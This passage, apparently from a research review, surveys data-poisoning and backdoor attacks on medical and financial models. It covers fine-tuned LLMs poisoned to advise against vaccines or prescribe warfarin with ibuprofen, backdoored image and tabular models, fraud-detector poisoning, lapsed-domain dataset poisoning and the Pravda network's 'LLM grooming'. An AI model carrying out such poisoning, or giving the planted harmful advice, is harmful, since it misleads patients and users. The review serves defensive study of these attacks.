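An attacker who controls the fine-tuning data needs far fewer examples. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who fine-tunes a model on harmful answers and then distributes it. They took 1,200 discharge notes from MIMIC-III, a public database of de-identified critical care records, and kept 200 for testing. For each note, GPT-4 wrote normal and harmful answers to three questions: whether the patient should receive a Covid-19 vaccine, which drugs to prescribe and which tests to order. The harmful answers argued against the vaccine, prescribed ibuprofen together with the blood thinner warfarin, or requested a long list of scans.

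The table compares models fine-tuned entirely on normal answers with models fine-tuned entirely on harmful ones. It gives the percentage of test patients for whom each model made the recommendation.

| Model | Vaccine, clean | Vaccine, poisoned | Dangerous drug pair, clean | Dangerous drug pair, poisoned | MRI scan, clean | MRI scan, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 20.4 | 0.5 | 60.2 | 45.5 | 97.0 |
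| GPT-4 | 99.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 77.1 | 21.9 | 85.1 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 100 | 12.9 | 5.5 | 94.5 | 46.8 | 98.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 86.6 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 80.6 | 18.9 | 83.6 |

The clean fine-tuned model is a better baseline than the original, because fine-tuning alone could change the answers greatly. Llama-2 70B recommended the vaccine for only 8% of patients before fine-tuning. The poisoned models behaved similarly on MIMIC-III notes and on patient summaries from published case reports. Their harmful outputs included prescribing ibuprofen to patients with kidney disease and suggesting MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers.

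The behaviour became more frequent as the team raised the share of harmful answers in the training set. For CT scans and X-rays, it levelled off once that share reached around 75%. Yang and colleagues conclude that attacks on complex medical tasks need a higher concentration of poisoned examples than the simple label changes in earlier studies. Their training set had a fixed size, so the number and the share of poisoned examples increased together, and the experiment cannot show which of the two mattered.

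Yang and colleagues report that poisoning caused little or no loss on general medical benchmarks. Their figures for GPT-4o mostly support this, but two of the nine comparisons show a drop of more than three standard errors. The model with harmful vaccine answers scored 69.9% on MedMCQA, against 73.6% for its clean counterpart. The model with the dangerous drug pair scored 61.2% on PubMedQA, against 67.7%. A hospital could not easily use these differences, because it would have no clean counterpart for comparison. A direct test would reveal much more. Anyone who asked the poisoned GPT-4 about vaccination for 20 suitable patients would see it refuse nearly all of them.

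The researchers also looked for ways to detect or weaken the attack. Rewording the questions lowered its success rate by an average of 43 percentage points in GPT-4o and 17 in Llama-3.3 70B. An attacker who knows of this defence can include reworded questions in the fine-tuning data. Against this adaptive attack, rewording lowered the rate by only about 10 points in GPT-4o and did not lower it in Llama.

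In an earlier experiment, described in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024) planted false drug recommendations in BioGPT, a small open model for biomedical text. They tested the original model and a version they had fine-tuned on 65,000 notes about breast cancer patients at the Mayo Clinic. For the data poisoning attack, they trained BioGPT on fluent answers, written by GPT-3.5-turbo, that included a chosen wrong term. The poisoned model then recommended mesna for diarrhoea instead of loperamide, the correct answer. A second attack edited the model's parameters directly, which is model poisoning rather than data poisoning.

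To test whether the poisoned answers would look suspicious, Das and colleagues measured their fluency and coherence. The poisoned answers scored about as well as the clean ones, but fluency scores cannot detect a false answer that is well written. Overlap with the correct answers fell from 1.00 to 0.73 in the version fine-tuned on Mayo Clinic notes, as expected if the attack replaced the key term. The paper does not give the number of poisoned examples, so it provides no evidence of how many such an attack needs.

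### Medical images

Image models can carry the usual kind of backdoor, triggered by a visual mark. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes such attacks on medical images as an established research area. One of the earlier papers it cites hides the trigger in an image's frequencies (the patterns of coarse and fine detail that make up a picture) and tests the attack on three medical benchmarks.

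Some medical image experiments use very small training sets, which makes a poisoning percentage hard to interpret. *BAPLe++* (2026) adapts large medical image models with 32 images per class and poisons 5% of those images. In a task with two classes, such as pneumonia or no pneumonia, that is about three images out of 64. The experiments cover six collections of chest X-rays and tissue slides. The trigger combines a square patch in one corner with faint noise that shifts each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 255. An attacker would need access to the scanner, the image archive or the connection between them to put the trigger into a patient's image.

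A model that explains its decisions is not necessarily safer. *Birds look like cars* (2025) planted backdoors in PIP-Net, a network that justifies each classification by pointing to parts of the image that resemble patterns it has learned. The triggers were small marks placed in a random corner of the image. PIP-Net is meant to abstain when an image is unlike its training data, but the backdoored models never abstained. The attack was considerably harder to plant in models that look for abnormalities in bone X-rays than in models that classify skin lesions. The paper attributes this to the X-ray models being harder to train in general, which would explain why they learned both the diagnosis and the backdoor poorly.

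### Whether 100 to 500 examples are enough

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) makes the most sweeping claim about medicine, but it is a review of 41 security studies and includes no experiments. It concludes that 100 to 500 poisoned examples can compromise health care systems regardless of dataset size, typically with success rates of at least 60%. It combines these findings with eight attack scenarios of its own.

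The paper's most striking numbers come from hypothetical scenarios. It opens with a radiology system that misses early lung cancers in certain groups because an insider added 250 images to a million, or 0.025%. No one has carried out this attack. In another scenario, 200 to 500 people visit clinics with scripted symptoms, at a total cost of $20,000 to $200,000, so that later models learn from their false medical histories. The paper's figures for how long attacks would go undiscovered, from a few months to five years, are expert estimates. Abtahi and colleagues state that the scenarios are not documented incidents and rate their confidence in each. They rate five "medium", three "low" and none "high", which they reserve for direct support from studies relevant to health care.

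The table of measured results lists the number of poisoned examples and the success rate for each type of model. Its "application domain" column names medical uses such as clinical documentation, but the column on study conditions mostly describes general laboratory tests. The language models learned from standard text datasets or artificial feedback. The main evidence for radiology and pathology comes from CIFAR and ImageNet, which contain everyday photographs, and from "some medical imaging datasets". The table therefore covers kinds of model that hospitals might use, but provides little evidence about medical tasks.

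Some of the table's references do not match their rows. For vision transformers, it cites a 2018 paper, but this type of network first appeared in 2020. One row gives 250 to 500 poisoned examples for language models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters and cites a 2023 paper on instruction tuning. However, these are the ranges in Souly and colleagues' study, where the planted behaviour was gibberish. A note under the table points to ten more references without matching them to rows, so some of the figures may have better support.

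A general threshold of 100 to 500 poisoned examples is doubtful, because the number needed varies so much between attacks. One of Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks needed about 30, while the attack on Pallakonda and colleagues' agent needed at least 750. Abtahi and colleagues cite Schwarzschild and colleagues' image benchmark in support of counting examples instead of percentages, but even the best attack in its CIFAR-10 tests usually failed with 500 poisoned images when the victim model was trained from scratch. Among the medical experiments, Alber and colleagues' smallest significant effect took 2,000 articles, and in Yang and colleagues' tests some harmful behaviours were still increasing when most of the 1,000 training examples were poisoned.

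The table's entry on federated learning has a similar weakness. In federated learning, each hospital trains a model on its own records and sends only the parameter changes to a central server, which combines them. The entry gives a success rate of at least 60% in a simulated federation where one participant held 250 poisoned examples, and it cites the same 2023 paper on instruction tuning. Federated learning still poses a real difficulty for defences, because a dishonest hospital can alter the parameter changes as well as its records. A guarantee that only assumes a limit on the number of corrupted records would not cover altered parameter changes.

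### Why medicine is exposed

Abtahi and colleagues list radiology technicians, laboratory staff, records personnel and research coordinators among the people who can add to a medical training set through their ordinary work. These people don't need to break into a computer system to poison the data, and existing quality checks target mistakes and technical failures more than deliberate changes.

An attacker who targets a rare condition has less genuine material to compete with. Alber and colleagues found that in The Pile, topics such as depression, stroke and blood pressure appear most often, while the names of particular drugs are among the rarest terms. Suppose an attacker adds 2,000 false articles about each of two drugs. If 200,000 genuine documents discuss the first drug and 2,000 discuss the second, the false articles make up about 1% of the documents on the first and half of those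 on the second. The poisoned share of the whole dataset is the same in both cases, so it is a poor measure of the danger on a particular topic. Alber and colleagues' headline figure of 0.001% is likewise a share of all the training text, most of which has nothing to do with vaccines.

Small numbers of patients also delay discovery. Suppose a model normally misses 10% of cases of a rare cancer and poisoning raises this to 30%. A hospital that sees ten such patients a year would expect three missed cases instead of one. Even without an attack, three or more misses would occur in about 7% of years, so one bad year would prove little. Twenty such hospitals that pooled their results would expect 60 misses instead of 20 and would see the problem. Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy law makes this kind of comparison harder. They acknowledge that US and European rules both permit data processing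 for security purposes, and describe the difficulty as an operational hurdle, not a legal ban.

The paper's best real example of slow correction is a standard formula for estimating kidney function, a case that involved no attacker. For decades, the formula included an adjustment for race that delayed Black patients' access to transplant evaluation. The adjustment was removed only in 2022, although it was visible in the formula, whereas a poisoned model's error would be hidden among its parameters. But a doctor who reviews the model's advice might catch such an error much sooner. Alber, Yang and Das and their colleagues all measured their models' output but did not test whether clinicians using the models would notice the bad advice or act on it.

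## Experiments on financial models

Bank customers supply part of the data that financial models are trained on. Someone who makes a transfer chooses the amount, the time and the recipient, and a thief with that person's login details can do the same. A loan applicant states an income and a purpose. None of these people needs access to the bank's computers to add a record to a future training set.

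Attackers cannot choose the label, because the bank decides which transfers count as fraud and which loans as defaults. The bank often decides late, since a fraud may come to light only when the customer complains, and a default only after months of missed payments. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) lists this delay, called verification latency, among the ways that attacking fraud detection differs from attacking image recognition. Until a fraud is discovered, its label depends partly on the model, because staff usually review only the transfers that the model flags, and the bank records the frauds it misses as legitimate.

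Frequent retraining adds missed frauds to the training data as legitimate transfers. Suppose a detector accepts any transfer up to 1.5 times the customer's largest recorded legitimate transfer. If that transfer was €1,000, a thief can take €1,500. The next update then raises the limit to €2,250, and if this continues, the eighth theft can reach about €25,600. A complaint that corrected the labels would return the limit to €1,500, so the thief's gain depends on how long the labels take to be corrected. Real detectors use many features instead of one limit, but they can drift in the same way.

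### Loan rates, drug doses and TRIM

The earliest detailed experiments assumed a simpler attacker, who adds invented records to the training set once. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) attacked linear regression in *Manipulating Machine Learning*. Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Their attacker could give the invented records any features and any answer within the range of the genuine data. The attacker aimed to raise the mean squared error, the average squared difference between predictions and true values.

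For this kind of model, the attacker can calculate exactly how a small change to a poisoned record would change the trained parameters. The paper's strongest attack used this calculation to adjust the features and answers of the poisoned records together. A quicker attack drew records with the same averages and correlations as the genuine ones, then pushed each value to the end of its range. It took a fraction of a second and usually did somewhat less damage.

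The financial test trained models to predict the interest rates of loans from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lending site. The team used 1,400 of the dataset's 887,383 loans, rescaled the rates to run from 0 to 1, and poisoned between 4% and 20% of the training set. At 20%, the strongest attack they compared on LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights, produced a mean squared error of 0.0376, while an attack adapted from earlier work on classifiers produced 0.027. These figures mean that the typical prediction was wrong by about 19% and 16% of the full range of rates, respectively, though the team did not convert the errors into money lost.

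The loan data was harder to poison than the other datasets, probably because loan rates do not follow a linear pattern and the clean model already made large errors. The paper also mentions an attack that multiplied the error by 155.7, but does not name the dataset. That figure cannot come from LASSO on the loan data, because the clean error would then have been about 0.0002.

The same attacks did far more damage to a model that predicted weekly doses of the blood thinner warfarin. The team again used 1,400 records, this time from a dataset of 5,700 patients. With 20% of the training set poisoned, LASSO's recommended dose changed by at least 93% for three quarters of patients and by at least 359% for one in ten. The median change was 139%, and it was still 75% with 8% poisoned. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) tested warfarin dosing again at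 a poisoning rate of only 2%, and reported that the iTrim defence significantly reduced the number of patients who would receive an unacceptable dose.

A poisoning budget of 20% means one invented record for every four genuine ones, which few outsiders could supply. Keeping the training data secret gave little protection, however. On the loan data, poison that Jagielski and colleagues designed using substitute records from the same source worked about as well as poison designed using the real training set.

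Standard statistical methods for handling outliers failed because the poisoned records resembled genuine ones. In a test on house prices, the attack multiplied the error of one model by 60, and Huber regression, which gives less weight to records far from the fitted line, made the error 3.28 times larger still. The team's own defence, TRIM, needs to know how many records are poisoned. If there are n genuine records and p poisoned ones, it works as follows:

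1. Pick n of the n + p records at random and fit the model to them.
2. Use this model to predict every record, and keep the n records with the smallest errors.
3. Fit the model again to those n records, and repeat from step 2 until the loss stops changing.

Under the strongest attacks, the error with TRIM stayed within 1% of the clean model's on every dataset, and on house prices it was sometimes lower.

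Jagielski and colleagues also proved a theorem, and for regression without a penalty on the weights the argument is short. Let E be the clean model's mean squared error on the n genuine training records. Now imagine the best possible solution to TRIM's problem, the set of n records and the model that together give the smallest total squared error. One available option is the n genuine records with the clean model, whose total is nE, so the best solution has a total of at most nE. It includes at most p poisoned records and therefore at least n − p genuine ones. The total error on those genuine records cannot exceed nE either, so their average error is at most

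nE / (n − p) = E / (1 − α), where α = p/n

If there are 20 poisoned records for every 100 genuine ones, this is 1.25E. The proof holds however the attacker designed the poison.

The theorem does not cover the model that TRIM actually returns, because TRIM may stop at a solution that small changes cannot improve but that is not the best one. The paper notes that no efficient method guarantees finding the best solution. The bound also leaves out up to p genuine records. Suppose a model predicts one number for everybody, and the ten genuine records are eight borrowers at 0 and two unusual borrowers at 1. The clean prediction is 0.2. An attacker adds two more records at 0. TRIM, set to discard two of the twelve records, keeps the ten zeros, drops both unusual borrowers and predicts 0. The theorem still holds, because the model fits eight genuine records perfectly, but the attacker has made TRIM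 discard the other two by adding records that look ordinary. The theorem also does not certify any individual prediction, since it bounds only an average over training records.

Later attacks exploit this kind of weakness. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) describes poison designed to escape notice as well as to do damage. Against the stealthiest version, most of the defences made the model's test error larger than it was with no defence.

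### Fraud detectors that train on their own verdicts

Experiments on fraud detection include the feedback that the regression experiments left out. *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) simulates a thief who has infected customers' devices and can watch their past transfers and make new ones in their name. The thief controls the number, timing and amounts of these new transfers but not their labels.

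The simulation used 475,767 transfers from an Italian bank, recorded between October 2014 and February 2015. The legitimate transfers were real, but the researchers had few genuine frauds, so they generated most of the frauds by a procedure that banking experts had checked, bringing frauds to about 1% of the data. They built six detectors, which in ordinary testing caught over 90% of frauds but raised between 3.7 and 7.7 false alarms for each correct alarm.

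The attack on each of 30 victims ran for two months. The thief first trained a substitute detector, then drafted transfers that imitated the victim's habits and lowered the amount until the substitute accepted them. The bank's detector judged whatever the thief submitted. If it flagged a transfer, the bank blocked the account. If not, the transfer joined the training data as legitimate, and after the next retraining the thief returned with larger or more frequent transfers. The bank gave recent transfers more weight, using

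weight = exp(−t/k)

where t is the transfer's age and k is half a year. A new transfer therefore counted about 2.7 times as much as one from six months before, which helps a detector follow customers' changing habits and also favours fresh poison.

The table shows how much the thief stole with the greediest strategy, in thousands of euros, when the bank retrained every two weeks. Each figure is the average of three simulations. The last two columns show the results with the proposed defence.

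| Detector | Attacker does not know the detector | Attacker knows everything | Detector unknown, with defence | Everything known, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | 63 | 280 | 55 | 210 |
| Logistic regression | 239 | 871 | 36 | 361 |
| Neural network | 273 | 488 | 151 | 375 |
| Random forest | 65 | 347 | 4 | 127 |
| Support vector machine | 350 | 1,029 | 31 | 162 |
| XGBoost | 265 | 468 | 0 | 146 |

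In the undefended tests, the frauds that entered the training data made up only 0.01% to 0.04% of all transfers, or roughly 55 to 200. The thief with full knowledge was never caught, while the thief who did not know the detector lost access to more than half of the victims during the attack, though often after stealing a good deal.

These sums include more than the effect of poisoning. Every accepted fraud is a successful test-time attack, and the thief keeps the money whether or not the bank retrains the detector. The weekly takings grew by 21% to 128% on average, but the thief's strategy was to raise the amounts anyway. Accepted frauds also became part of the victim's spending history, from which the detector calculated many of its features, so later thefts could look more normal even to a detector with unchanged parameters. None of the four experiments included a run in which the bank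 kept the original detector, which would have separated these effects. Retraining weekly instead of every two weeks generally made no substantial difference, although it nearly doubled the losses when the detector was a neural network and the thief had full knowledge.

The experiments also gave the attackers generous access. Even the thief who knew nothing about the detector had a large set of real transfers from the same bank on which to train the substitute. Paladini and colleagues acknowledge that such data would be hard to obtain. They also assume that a victim is safe only once the detector raises an alarm, so no customer notices the missing money and complains. It is a strong assumption that people who have each lost thousands of euros would stay silent for two months, and the feedback depends on it.

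The proposed defence copies real transfers, changes details such as the recipient and the internet connection, and keeps the copies that the detector wrongly accepts. The bank then retrains the detector with these copies labelled as frauds. The defence worked mainly by stopping the thief's first attempt. After one fraud got through, the detector remained poor at catching later ones. False alarms rose by 13% to 83%, depending on the detector. Searching the training data for anomalies did not consistently help, because the frauds imitated ordinary spending. The researchers also argue that TRIM would not suit this problem, since the poison harms only a few customers and may build up too slowly to show in the overall error.

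Other evidence on fraud assumes an attacker who can rewrite labels. *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a survey of attacks on financial models by Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), describes a 2025 experiment in which Kure and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels in an insurance dataset at random. The share of frauds that the model caught fell from 88% to 47%. Because frauds are rare, 5% of the labels can be a large budget. If frauds made up 1% of the records, as in the Italian data, an attacker could relabel every fraud with a fifth of that budget. The survey does not give the share of fraud in the insurance data. An employee with access to the claims database might be able to make these changes, but an outsider who files false claims could not.

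There is even less evidence from finance on slow poisoning over many rounds of retraining. The survey cites a 2024 study by Zhan and colleagues that used artificial two-dimensional data. The error rate was only 0.73% after ten rounds but reached 30% by the fifteenth, so a bank watching the early rounds of a similar attack would have little warning. The survey itself suggests extending the result to credit and fraud models.

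### Backdoors in customer records

A backdoor in a lending model could use a particular combination of entries on an application form as its trigger. An applicant who knew the combination would get the decision the attacker chose. Unlike a patch on an image, such a trigger must consist of values that the form permits and that look plausible together.

*CatBack* (2025) planted backdoors in models of tabular data through the numbers that encode categories. In most runs on one dataset, the models assigned the attacker's target class to over 80% of records with the trigger, and this rate rose only slightly with the share of poisoned records. Results on the other datasets were similar, although the choice of target class made a large difference on a small one. One of the five datasets concerns credit cards, and others concern forest cover and particle physics. The experiments show that models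 of tabular data can be backdoored, but they do not reproduce a lender's checks on applications or the delay before it learns who has repaid.

The attacker's access matters more here than the success rate. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023) assumes an attacker who has the training set and can alter chosen features, sometimes with the labels too. According to the paper, this could happen if the company hires an untrustworthy firm to train the model, or if the attacker controls one of the company's data sources. An ordinary borrower is in neither position. In principle, a group of borrowers could create correctly labelled poison by putting the trigger in their loan applications and repaying the loans, but they would have to pay the interest and wait for the loans to enter a training set.

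The type of model may also affect which attack works. Help Net Security's *How data manipulation could be used to trick fraud detection algorithms* describes an experiment on e-commerce fraud in which complex models were more vulnerable to backdoors, and simple ones to attacks that lowered their overall performance.

### Markets, and attacks that only resemble poisoning

In the clearest poisoning experiment on market data, the attacker would also need inside access. According to Zeng and colleagues, Gallagher and colleagues (2022) trained networks on public stock and futures prices to predict when to buy or sell. They tested how profitable each training example was, then swapped the "buy" and "sell" labels of the least profitable ones. Changing 10% of the examples raised trading losses by more than 130%. A trading firm would normally calculate such labels itself from later prices, so an outsider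 could change them only by breaking into its systems or moving the market.

The same survey classifies a 2016 study by Alfeld and colleagues as data poisoning, although the attack does not change the trained model. It alters recent values in a series, such as natural gas prices, that a fixed model uses to forecast later ones. Suppose a model forecasts that each day's price change will be half of the previous day's. If an attacker falsifies today's change from 2 to 4, the forecast for tomorrow rises from 1 to 2, and the forecast for the day after rises from 0.5 to 1. The model's parameter is still one half, so its forecasts recover when it receives correct prices again. Poisoning would change the parameter, which would alter the forecasts even when the prices are correct.

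This confusion makes the evidence look larger than it is. The survey's section on data poisoning describes eight studies in detail. Three of them, including Alfeld and colleagues', used financial data. The other five used images, text, artificial points or ratings of cloud services, and the survey argues that their methods would transfer to finance.

Some of the most striking results on financial systems also come from test-time attacks. Guo (2019) reports an attack on a fraud detector used by Taobao, a large Chinese shopping platform. Small changes to transactions lowered the detector's average precision, a measure of how well it ranks frauds above legitimate transactions, from nearly 90% to as little as 20%. Lunghi designed FRAUD-RLA, an attack on credit card fraud detectors that learns by trial and error to produce fraudulent transactions a detector will accept. Transactions from either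 attack could poison a detector if its operator later trained it on them with the wrong labels, but a successful evasion does not show whether this would happen or how much damage it would do.

Research on financial language models has a similar gap. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) concerns test-time attacks, in which false information reaches trading agents while they are in use. Zeng and colleagues' survey sorts attacks on financial AI into seventeen kinds. The four that target language models all work through prompts, news or retrieved documents, and none involves poisoning the training text. Souly and colleagues used 250 documents to plant a backdoor that made their models produce gibberish. Their result suggests that a model trained on scraped financial news could also be exposed, but they did not test whether a backdoor could change a trade or a credit decision.

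## What has been observed outside the laboratory

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers put the poison into the training data themselves, but a real attacker has to get it there without the developer's help. Measurements show that outsiders could have altered widely used public datasets, and investigators have found propaganda in the web text that developers train on. Evidence that any of this changed a deployed model is much weaker.

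### Access to public datasets

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of ten public image datasets an outsider could have controlled. Large collections of captioned images are often published as lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images, sometimes years later. In the meantime some of the domain names lapse, and whoever buys one can put different images at the old addresses. In 2023, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. Newer datasets had the same problem. On the day COYO-700M came out, 0.1% of its images were already on lapsed domains that cost less than $1,000 to buy.

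To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the team bought six lapsed domains from each, served no images and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They then simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images that an attacker could have controlled for $1,000. A model trained on this copy misclassified the targeted image in 60% of trials. Another version of the attack made a safety filter treat a chosen image as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

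Developers train on copies of Wikipedia that are released on a regular schedule, and the copying process goes through the articles in a predictable order. A false edit made just before an article is copied would stay in the copy even if editors removed it from the live page minutes later. From past edit records, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get false edits into 6.5% of English articles and between 0.95% and 25.3% of articles in other languages. They made no edits themselves and expect bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below these rates.

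Maintainers have partly fixed this problem. Six of the datasets now come with a cryptographic hash for each image, a short code that no longer matches if the image changes at all, and the team added a hash check to the most popular download program. But three datasets released after the paper first appeared have no hashes. The check also rejects images with harmless changes, such as resizing. CC3M, an older dataset, had 3.3 million images, of which 2.9 million were still online in 2023. Only 1.1 million of those matched the originals, so a user who applied the check would lose 62% of the images still available.

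For Wikipedia, the team recommended copying articles in random order or holding each copy back while trusted editors remove vandalism. Lengthening the delay from five minutes to one day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Neither remedy suits Common Crawl, which has no editors and no trusted original to compare against.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already exploited lapsed domains. In CC3M they found one suspicious domain, whose new owner was only showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, more than four million domains had at least one changed image. They inspected a few thousand of these, including the 700 with the most changes, and none appeared malicious. This inspection is fair evidence against a large, crude attack on LAION-400M, but it could have missed a small one because it covered only about one in a thousand of those domains.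 Their own simulated attack needed only 1,000 images.

### The Pravda network and what chatbots retrieve

The best-documented apparent attempt to influence language models is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network has 150 sites, and *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that it published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, coined the term "LLM grooming" for flooding the web with text so that models will repeat it. The evidence that the network intends this is circumstantial, largely that the sites publish so much and seem to have so few readers. The researchers who coined the term wrote only of a "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks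 flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

A chatbot may repeat a Pravda article because the model learned it in training, which would be data poisoning, or because the chatbot found it in a web search while answering. If the article came from a search, the operator can solve the problem by blocking the site, but that doesn't affect text the model has already learned.

News coverage has often confused training data with the data that chatbots retrieve when they answer. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.55% of answers, rebutted them in 48.22% and gave no answer in the rest, according to the news digest infoDOCKET (2025). The headline in the Russian news outlet Meduza (2025) said that the network had flooded training data, but the NewsGuard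 statement quoted in the article refers to "retrieved data".

A later audit found much lower rates. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 questions to four chatbots in Britain and Switzerland, repeating each question to collect 416 answers in total. Only 5% of the answers supported the false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) referred to a Pravda site, and just four of those used the site to support a falsehood. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure ones designed to evade safety filters, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it.

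Alyukov and colleagues attribute the references to "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little. If grooming had worked, they argue, Pravda sites would turn up in answers to all kinds of questions. Instead, all 34 references came from questions about narrow claims rather than widely debunked ones. This is good evidence that the network had no broad influence on these chatbots, but weaker evidence against targeted influence, because an attacker who concentrated on obscure topics would produce the same pattern. The network may also be exploiting data voids on purpose. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, notes earlier research suggesting that hostile states do this.

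Two more recent studies also examined what chatbots cite. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty* reports that the German broadcaster NDR got references to Pravda in only two of 30 queries, although the network's German site had published over 800,000 articles in three years. The British think tank Demos tested five models on claims from a different Russian outlet, which is under EU sanctions. Lasi.lv's *Mākslīgā intelekta čatboti citē Kremļa propagandu* reports that 16.6% of answers used the outlet's material in a way that could spread its propaganda and 52% rejected the false claims. OpenAI replied that the model tested was no longer in use and had been available only to developers, not in ChatGPT. According to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026), Demos uses the term "RAG poisoning" for planting false material where a chatbot's search will find it, which does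 not alter training data.

### Propaganda in training text

Evidence about training itself comes from *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), for which the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) counted pages from the network's English site in Common Crawl. It found 37 in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. That is a tiny share of a monthly crawl, which contains about two billion items, but it is about 160 times the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor. DFRLab cites their result as a sign of how little text an attacker needs. The comparison is loose, because those 250 documents were all used to train the same response to the same trigger, whereas Pravda articles cover many subjects and contain no trigger.

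DFRLab could not test whether a model had learned the Pravda pages. Its method requires a large base model, which continues a text and has not been trained to act as an assistant. DFRLab used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has no training data from after December 2023, and most of the Pravda pages are newer. The researchers therefore tested older propaganda. They gave the model the first sentence of a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times in 2023.

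This shows that propaganda can pass a large developer's filters and affect the trained model's parameters. We don't know from this whether the model would present the claim as true when asked about it, or whether RT wrote the article with models in mind.

Other propaganda left no such trace. Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of them. Meta may have filtered them out, or the model may have learned from them without memorising their wording. Glassbridge, a Chinese-linked network, probably left no trace because of how its pages are built. They load their text with a script that Common Crawl's program does not run, so the archived copies DFRLab checked were empty.

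Propaganda can also reach training data through sites that developers trust. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to Pravda sites among Wikipedia's sources. The developers of TildeOpen, a language model for European languages, removed the Pravda network's domains from its training text, along with other sites under EU sanctions. But blocking the Pravda domains would not remove a Wikipedia sentence that relies on them.

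### Campaigns to feed models bad data

In 2026 people opposed to AI began openly asking others to poison its training data. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a project launched in January that gives website owners links to practically endless faulty computer code, which they can hide in their pages for scrapers. A source told The Register that the project's members work for major US AI companies. Landymore notes that nobody yet knows how many sites will take part or how easily developers can filter the code out. The project would probably need very wide participation to do general damage, because such damage depends on the poisoned share of the data.

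The Reddit forum r/poison, also created in January, had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). AdNews says such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary draws on pages found at the time of the query, so the false claim may never have entered a model's training data.

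### Hospitals and banks

None of the medical or financial studies described earlier documents the poisoning of a model that a hospital or bank was using. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* suggests that such models are more attractive targets than public chatbots because they often have narrower datasets and fewer security checks, but it gives no example of an attack. Carlini and colleagues wrote that they knew of no real poisoning attack on web-scale datasets. In a talk on the same work, *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, Carlini (2023) counted about 6,000 papers on attacks against machine learning and "almost no 'real' attacks".

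One explanation is that attackers have easier options. Alyukov and colleagues point out that malicious users routinely use AI for ordinary tasks such as writing phishing messages. A thief can also steal from a bank account without poisoning a fraud detector.

Successful poisoning could also go unnoticed, since ordinary tests miss backdoors and the standard benchmarks did not detect the poisoning in Alber and colleagues' medical models. An operator who noticed bad output might mistake it for an ordinary error, and one who traced it to an attack might prefer not to disclose the attack.

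If each poisoned model had a 1% chance of coming to public attention, the chance of hearing about none of 50 such models would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. If the chance of discovery were 50%, the chance that five poisoned models would all stay hidden would be about 3%. Nobody has measured the real rate of discovery for clinical or financial models, so a lack of reports is of little use in estimating how many attacks have succeeded, and it is not evidence that hidden attacks are common.

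### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act names data poisoning in its rules for "high-risk" systems. Paragraph 5, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires technical solutions that include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attempts to manipulate the training data. It lists model poisoning and test-time attacks separately. Paragraph 4 requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs.

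Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals count as high-risk. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, an AI system is also high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess the product. This covers most medical devices that use AI, but can exclude some low-risk devices that manufacturers may certify themselves.

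These duties do not apply yet. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. The duties for credit scoring now start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026, and those for medical devices on 2 August 2028 instead of in August 2027. The rules for devices may change again before then. The Commission can limit requirements that duplicate existing device law, and in December 2025 it proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI.

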